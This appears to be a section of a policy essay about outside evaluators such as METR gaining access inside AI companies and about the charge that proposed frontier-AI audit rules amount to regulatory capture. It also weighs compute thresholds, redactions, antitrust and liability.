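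### Evaluators inside the companies

Rules based on company data require someone who can see that data. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. To check a compute limit without seeing the architecture, an evaluator might have to use records of how long the chips ran, because the usual calculation requires the number of active parameters.

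Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no shares in the company they examine. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how well this can work and where it falls short. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 under an earlier agreement. METR's staff interviewed researchers and saw training data, compute figures, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They calculated that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth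 in training compute was not the cause, which an outsider without this access could not have established.

But the public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own staff disagreed, and that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than they should.

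Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defense that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a real difficulty for a pause, since publishing efficient methods would help people get around its limits. But a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would say the same thing. A second evaluator, or a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, could examine the same evidence and help the public tell a legitimate concern from commercial secrecy.

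The terms for outside evaluators have been improving. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, came out in October under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, though Anthropic removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. It can require only narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Only evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

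Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose their evaluators, and could presumably stop inviting the critical ones. A law could take that choice away and define what evaluators must be able to see, which the companies are still negotiating. Mowshowitz thinks the labs have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" seemed to promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He asks who would decide whether a company's risk report is good enough. Evaluators can help assess the report, but in a pause somebody with legal authority has to act on what they find.

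### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and similar duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that companies making many small custom models could not. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described the same worry, observing that the leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

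The history of American airlines supports the general concern about regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. The column also argues that companies prefer audits to liability because an audit has a fixed cost, while the cost of liability grows with the harm a product does.

Amodei answers that his rules would apply only or mainly to companies developing frontier models. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Sacks has granted that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. Much of their dispute is therefore about drafting. Sacks believes that the draft bill would add the compute used to fine-tune a model to that used to train the original. Suppose a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^20. The total is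 above the 10^25 threshold, so the startup could face audits and embedded evaluators, even though it did only a 200,000th of the training. If Sacks has read the draft correctly, this is a serious mistake, but the drafters could fix it by counting only the compute that each company uses itself, as SB 53 does.

VandeHei and Allen give another reply from safety advocates, who have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. This is a reason to regulate some small developers, but it doesn't show that they could afford the same audits as Anthropic. A regulator could pay for small companies' audits or give them a shorter test aimed at the danger in question. Fortune (2026) answered an earlier version of Sacks's complaint by pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

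Hashim complains that the draft bill is too weak, while Sacks thinks it is too strict. Both could be right, because a company that had captured a rule would want it to be light on itself and heavy on smaller rivals. Hashim's complaint therefore doesn't refute the charge of capture. Testing that charge requires calculating what the rule would cost each kind of company and what it would stop each from doing.

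Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Sacks has called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Townhall reports. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's published work is some evidence of its independence, because it has rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic risk report and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks, in turn, as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. These connections don't prove either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason not to let either side write the rules alone.

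Sacks would rather have no approval system. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the leading labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and to leave the rest to product liability and market pressure. He also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they produce. But companies that want to slow down together have a reason to ask for one, because they could be sued. In September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A company that slows down alone avoids that legal risk but may lose customers to a rival that doesn't slow down.

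An advantage of liability is that no expert has to choose a threshold in advance, because a court decides after the harm, when the facts are clearer. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. They are probably right about the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue.

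A government that creates an approval system can watch for regulatory capture by publishing who applies, how long they wait and who gets permission. No new company got through in the airline industry for four decades, and even ten years without one would give the public good reason to suspect the officials or their rules. During a full pause nobody gets permission to train above the limit, so the figures to watch would be exemptions and waivers, and it would be a warning sign if most of them went to the largest companies.
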